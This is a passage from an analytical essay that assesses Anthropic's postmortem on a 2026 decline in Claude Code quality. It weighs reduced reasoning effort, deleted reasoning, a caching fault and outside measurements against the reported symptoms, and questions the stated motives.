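Both the lower effort and the loss of earlier reasoning could produce such behaviour, and the timing of the count fits the effort change. The length limit can't explain the symptoms Laurenzo reported, because it did not yet exist in early April, when PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* covered the complaint. So InfoQ can't be right that the symptoms align closely with all three of Anthropic's causes.

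The postmortem also leaves part of the audit unexplained. The audit estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 67 percent by late February, before any of the three changes. In reply, bcherny pointed out that a setting in Claude Code hides the model's reasoning from the interface and keeps it out of locally stored records. Claude had helped to analyse those records and may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a serious objection to the measurements of reasoning, but it doesn't affect the count of sessions in which Claude gave up early, which is based on visible behaviour. However, that count comes from one team, whose work may have changed.

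Cherny also named a possible cause that is missing from the postmortem. Since 9 February, Opus 4.6 had by default decided for itself how long to reason at each turn. Cherny read five of another user's sessions, all set to high effort. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had not reasoned at all, while the turns with a lot of reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that the model was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested switching the feature off. That user tried it and still got poor results, but another reported a huge improvement. It is unclear from the published account whether Anthropic investigated and found no fault or regarded this as a matter for the model's developers.

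A company's own account is strongest on dates and mechanisms, because only the company can see its code and release records. Outsiders can check some details, such as the behaviour of the caching fault, which fits the API's public documentation. Anthropic also admits mistakes it had reason to play down, which makes those admissions more credible.

The account is less convincing on whether its list of causes is complete. Anthropic's first notice in 2025, reproduced in Willison's *Claude degraded quality*, described one faulty rollout that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 12 September, the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem five days later listed three faults, the earliest dating from 5 August. Anthropic's explanation of the 2026 decline also expanded over time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering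 missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

A postmortem also can't prove a motive. Anthropic said it lowered the effort and deleted old reasoning mainly to reduce waiting. Both changes also save computing power, and some users suspected that this was the real purpose. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, though it denies ever degrading its models on purpose. The caching fault is poor evidence that Anthropic was deliberately saving computing power, since it made the servers process more text.

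The size of the decline is also uncertain. Anthropic published the share of requests affected by the routing error of 2025, but gave no such figure for the changes of 2026. Nolan cites measurements by two outside security companies. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. This comparison between models can't show whether Claude Code became worse during those weeks. TrustedSec measured a 47 percent drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and the share of tasks completed, but Nolan doesn't report how many tasks TrustedSec used or which weeks it compared.

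An outside team could have measured the decline by running a fixed set of tasks through Claude Code every few days, with a break of more than an hour in some sessions. Running the same tasks directly through the API would not have shown the decline, because none of the three changes affected the API.
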